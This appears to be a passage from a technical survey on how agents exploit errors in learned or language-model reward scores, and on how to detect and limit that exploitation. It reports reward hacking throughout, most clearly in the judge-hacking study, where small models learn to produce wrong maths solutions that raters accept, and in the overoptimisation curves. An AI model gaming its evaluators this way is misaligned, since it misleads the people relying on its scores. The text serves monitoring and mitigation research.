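Later stages need their own samples, and if there is a heuristic reward, agents trained on it can supply them. The sample should also include some unusual behaviour, because random and expert policies may both miss the places where a score is wrong. An easy way to get it is to mix the two policies within an episode, as Gleave and colleagues did. If the designer has added a requirement, such as keeping off the wet half of the floor, some pairs should contrast meeting that requirement with completing the task. Comparing a dry route that never reaches the door with a wet route that does would show how much weight the requirement has in the rater's scores.

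For each stage, it makes sense to report the spread of scores among the agent's likely actions, and to report accuracy separately for large and small differences in the reference. If the scores will be added up along a trajectory, the check should compare their totals. Asking about some wrongly ordered pairs several times, in both orders, shows whether the errors are random or consistent. Groups of 200 independent pairs are large enough to detect serious problems but too small to distinguish 53% accuracy from chance, since a rater that guesses would get between about 43% and 57% right.

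A short training run tests all of this at once. But a failure may come from the learning algorithm rather than the rater, so the test needs a control, such as Yu's runs with perfect comparisons. On Yu's small task, five trial runs cost about $25 and revealed a problem that two calibrations had missed.

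## How agents exploit errors in the scores, and how to notice it

Training makes highly scored behaviour more frequent, including behaviour that the rater scores highly by mistake, so the rater's errors become more common during training than in the sample used to test the rater.

### Why picking the best score also picks errors

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at a task and an engineer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and true values are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. The highest score is on average 2.5 above the mean. An attempt's expected true value is only half as far above the mean as its score, so the chosen attempt's true value is on average about 1.25 above the mean, half of what perfect selection would gain.

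Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a score that equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise:

$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the true value, so only a quarter of the apparent gain is real. More selection still always helps, because this kind of noise never grows faster than the true differences.

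Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose the score is exactly right, except that one attempt in a thousand gets a random bonus far larger than any real difference in quality. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scored attempt, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Attempts | Perfect score | Normal errors, correlation 0.5 | Perfect except for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
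| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

A test on 100 attempts would show perfect agreement nine times out of ten. But among 10,000 attempts, at least one almost certainly has a bonus, and the engineer then picks an attempt of average quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the errors are independent of the true value and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values ("heavy tails"), the average true value of everything scoring above a threshold falls back toward the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but their extremes are rare enough ("light tails"), and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit. The two reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed,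 but they say that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

A scale from 0 to 10 rules out enormous scores, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a protection, but the protection is partial because a mistaken 10 ties with a deserved one. If 5% of attempts deserve a 10 and another 5% get one by mistake, half of the 10s are mistakes, however many attempts there are. If attempts that get a 10 by mistake are easier to produce than successes, an agent that learns from the scores can come to produce them more often.

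### A curve that rises and then falls

Learning from the scores is riskier than using them only to select among attempts, because learning also changes the attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* explains that the attempts move further and further from the reward model's data.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now outdated. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

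They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of the answers that the new policy gives. Picking the best of 100 answers corresponds to 3.6 units, called nats. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

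Here $\alpha$ sets the initial benefit and $\beta$ the strength of the decline. To find the peak for reinforcement learning, we set the derivative, $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, to zero. This gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.7$ (7.4 nats). The gain has fallen to zero by $d = 7.4$ (55 nats), and at $d = 10$ the chatbot is 1.5 points worse than before training. The proxy score keeps rising. When picking the best of $n$ answers instead, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

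Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data led to better results and less decline. The size of the chatbot had little effect on where the peak came. Independent noise would only slow the rise and can't explain the later fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data.

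*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the known bias toward long answers did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly like

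$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}.$$

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million only doubles $\ln M$, which raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

This rule applies to a small reward model trained on a rater's labels, and it assumes that the only errors in the labels are random. If the rater consistently prefers the wrong thing, training on more of its labels will make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

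### When a reward counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could ever make the true reward worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

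"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two fixed sets of rooms in opposite orders.

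That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the second proxy, cleaning only the attic earns 1 point, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9. But the second policy is worth more to the owner, 1.9 compared with 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them treats all policies as equal. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not remove this limit.

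A language model's scores are therefore almost always hackable in this sense, but Skalse and colleagues stress that an agent won't necessarily hack them. The definition also covers harmless cases, in which a policy with a low score has a high true reward and the agent never finds it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to the checks practitioners can make. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the starting policy had. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys when people drove normally. But automated cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it never arrived.

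### Wrong sums that a rater accepts

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model as the rater, which read the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward came from the difference between the rater's preferences for "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. The table shows a model with 0.5 billion parameters before training and after 150 steps, tested on problems not used in its training. Ranking accuracy is the chance that, before training, the rater scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

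| Source of the reward | Ranking accuracy | Solutions the rater accepts | Solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| The correct answers | – | – | 33% → 32% |

Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, there was no clear rise before the fall. However, the last row shows that this small model did not improve measurably even when the rewards were correct. A model with 1.5 billion parameters makes a better test, because correct rewards raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. None of the raters improved it detectably.

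The 7-billion-parameter rater accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The solution reads well, and someone skimming it could easily miss the mistake too.

Across 12 combinations of rater and model, raters with higher ranking accuracy before training accepted fewer additional wrong answers as training progressed (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone was a poor predictor. Among raters with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 37% to 85% of the gap between its starting level and 100%. These models are all small and old by now, and current raters would probably catch most wrong sums.

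### A banana and an ice cream cone

A stronger rater with a better prompt can determine whether training succeeds on a real robot. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to "put the fruit in the bowl". Its existing policy kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10% of the time. TOPReward's token-probability rewards were high for picking up either object, and the success rate after training with them was 5%. D&A gave no reward for attempts with the cone, and the success rate reached 100% after about 90 minutes.

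D&A, short for "Describe and Assess", is a way of prompting a vision-language model:

1. The model lists the objects in the scene, using the video and the instruction.
2. A separate call describes what the robot did, using the video and the list but not the instruction.
3. A third call receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

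Hiding the instruction in the second step is meant to stop the model from assuming success. Memmel and colleagues had seen this problem in GPT-5.3. They showed the model a video of a robot folding a shirt but said that the robot was unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded changes between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

The list of objects was essential. On a set of robot videos, Kendall's tau between the scores and the true order of attempts was 0.49 for a plain prompt and 0.63 for the full method. Without the list, tau fell to 0.46 because the description often left out the object that mattered.

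The robot comparison covers one task, and the two methods used different models. D&A ran on Gemini 3 Flash and TOPReward on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, because Gemini 3 does not provide the token probabilities TOPReward needs. But the result fits Liang and colleagues' tests, in which TOPReward was no better than chance at withholding credit from failed attempts.

### A critic whose accuracy stayed the same

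An agent can also exploit errors in the scores when every label is correct. Yu trained a model on error-free comparisons to estimate the value of each action, then used only those estimates to assign credit to actions. For about the first 1.2 million steps in HalfCheetah, this agent learned faster than any other agent that used comparisons. After that it got steadily worse, while the model's accuracy on pairs stayed at about 0.67.

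The accuracy figure measured whether the model ordered *states* correctly. It did not cover the errors about *actions* that the agent was exploiting. The table shows the final returns after 3 million steps.

| How actions get credit | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Observed comparisons | 1,481 | 1,881 |
| Observed comparisons, corrected by a learned critic | 2,196 | 2,114 |
| Learned model alone | 798 | 522 |

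Yu advises keeping the observed comparison in the calculation and never relying on a learned model alone to assign credit. An observed comparison depends on what actually happened, so an action that the model overrates still loses its comparisons.

### What to monitor

The following checks can run alongside training:

1. Measure agreement again on the current policy's own behaviour, which Yu's first test for landings on the left half of the pad did not cover.
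2. Plot the score and an independent measure of task success on the same chart. If no automatic measure exists, a person can label a sample of episodes at each check.
3. Watch the episodes with the highest scores, since errors accumulate there. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists kinds of hacking to look for, including exploiting bugs in the environment and interfering with the reward mechanism itself.
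4. Score a sample with a second rater from a different model family. Its scores should stay out of the reward, because otherwise the agent will learn to satisfy both.
5. Decide before training when to stop.

Researchers need to choose the measure of success as carefully as the score. Someone who counted only collisions would have missed that Anvar and colleagues' drivers were overcautious. Nagori's copying models gave wrong answers, which faithfulness scores alone would not have shown.

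A useful additional check is Wang's measure of false acceptance, the share of failed attempts that score above a threshold. The threshold is set before training so that 80% of successful attempts exceed it. With the 7-billion-parameter rater, this share rose from 16% to 47% during training for the smaller model, while that model's accuracy on new problems did not change, so the measure detected the problem before task success declined. With most raters, the share rose by 30% of the possible distance within 25 training steps, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late.

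Success rates during training can overstate how much an agent has improved. With the same rater, the share of correct solutions during training rose from 23% to 47%, but accuracy on new problems barely changed when Wang had the model always choose the most likely word. During training, the model picked its words at random according to their probabilities, and it was mostly becoming more likely to give the answers that were already most probable. Success should therefore be measured on new cases, with the agent acting as it will in use.

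Small test samples make measured success rates noisy. With 200 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 10 points between two checks could be chance. Choosing the version of the agent with the best result also tends to overstate its success rate. Even if the true rate never changes, the best of 20 independent checks will be about 6.5 points too high on average, so the chosen version needs a final test on new episodes.

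A stopping rule might halt training if the score has risen at two checks in a row while task success is more than 10 points below its best, or if over 40% of failures pass the threshold. It would then restore the version with the highest task success. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them early, because someone watching a score climb can nearly always find a reason to continue.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting policy

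The most common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty takes little compute, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A policy can then raise its average score without limit by producing a rare, enormously overrated output slightly more often, which hardly changes the KL divergence.

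Laidlaw and colleagues suggest penalising differences in the states and actions that the policy visits, instead of only differences in its choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a small change in action, giving slightly less insulin each time, eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They also suggest replacing the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$, which is the ratio of new to old frequency, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. If an action becomes 100 times more frequent, its log-ratio in the KL divergence is only 4.6, while its ratio in $\chi^2$ is 100.

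They also prove a lower limit on the true gain. If the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \geq \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

For $\chi^2 = 1$, the proxy gain must exceed 0.87 to guarantee any improvement when $r = 0.5$, but only 0.44 when $r = 0.9$. A better rater therefore allows more drift. The table shows each method's true reward after training with its best penalty strength (higher is better).

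| Task | Starting policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent. In all four tasks, optimising the proxy without a penalty was much worse than not training. The penalties look slightly better here than they would in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward. The proxies were also hand-written or learned rewards rather than direct ratings by a language model.

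A drift penalty is useful only when the starting policy is worth staying close to, as with a pretrained chatbot or a robot that already succeeds sometimes. If an agent starts by moving at random, the penalty would mostly keep it moving at random.

### More raters, retraining and better judges

Averaging several raters reduces the errors they do not share. If each rater's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, averaging three raters with independent errors raises the correlation to 0.71. If two thirds of the error variance is common to all raters, averaging three raises it only to 0.55, and adding more can never raise it above 0.58. Since language models often make the same mistakes, using three instead of one may improve the scores very little. Using different model families, prompts or descriptions is more likely to help than calling similar models repeatedly.

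Retraining the reward model on the agent's new behaviour addresses the decline more directly. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains.

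Developers can also look for errors before the agent finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, such as good answers with low scores. These answers then become new training data. The retrained reward model kept its general performance and relied less on superficial features. For a robot, developers could search for failed attempts with high scores, label them correctly and retrain the reward model. The main effort would be labelling, because someone has to know which attempts failed.

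Consulting a stronger model only when the small one is uncertain takes less compute. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) has a small model estimate its own uncertainty about each pair of answers and sends the uncertain pairs to a strong language model. This improved both accuracy and the trained chatbots more than sending the same number of pairs at random. However, this method doesn't catch mistakes the small model makes with confidence, and an agent in training will tend to find those mistakes.

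*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem without using a better judge. Its rater may decline to answer when two videos look too similar. A small model learns to predict when that will happen, and the system chooses pairs that are both informative and likely to get an answer. On six simulated robot tasks, agents succeeded about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement came from two tasks, opening a drawer (87% against 11%) and pressing a button (58% against 13%). Some of the improvement is also due to a reward program that a language model wrote to guide the agent's first attempts. Declining to answer keeps guesses out of the training data, but like the estimate of uncertainty, it does not protect against confident wrong answers.
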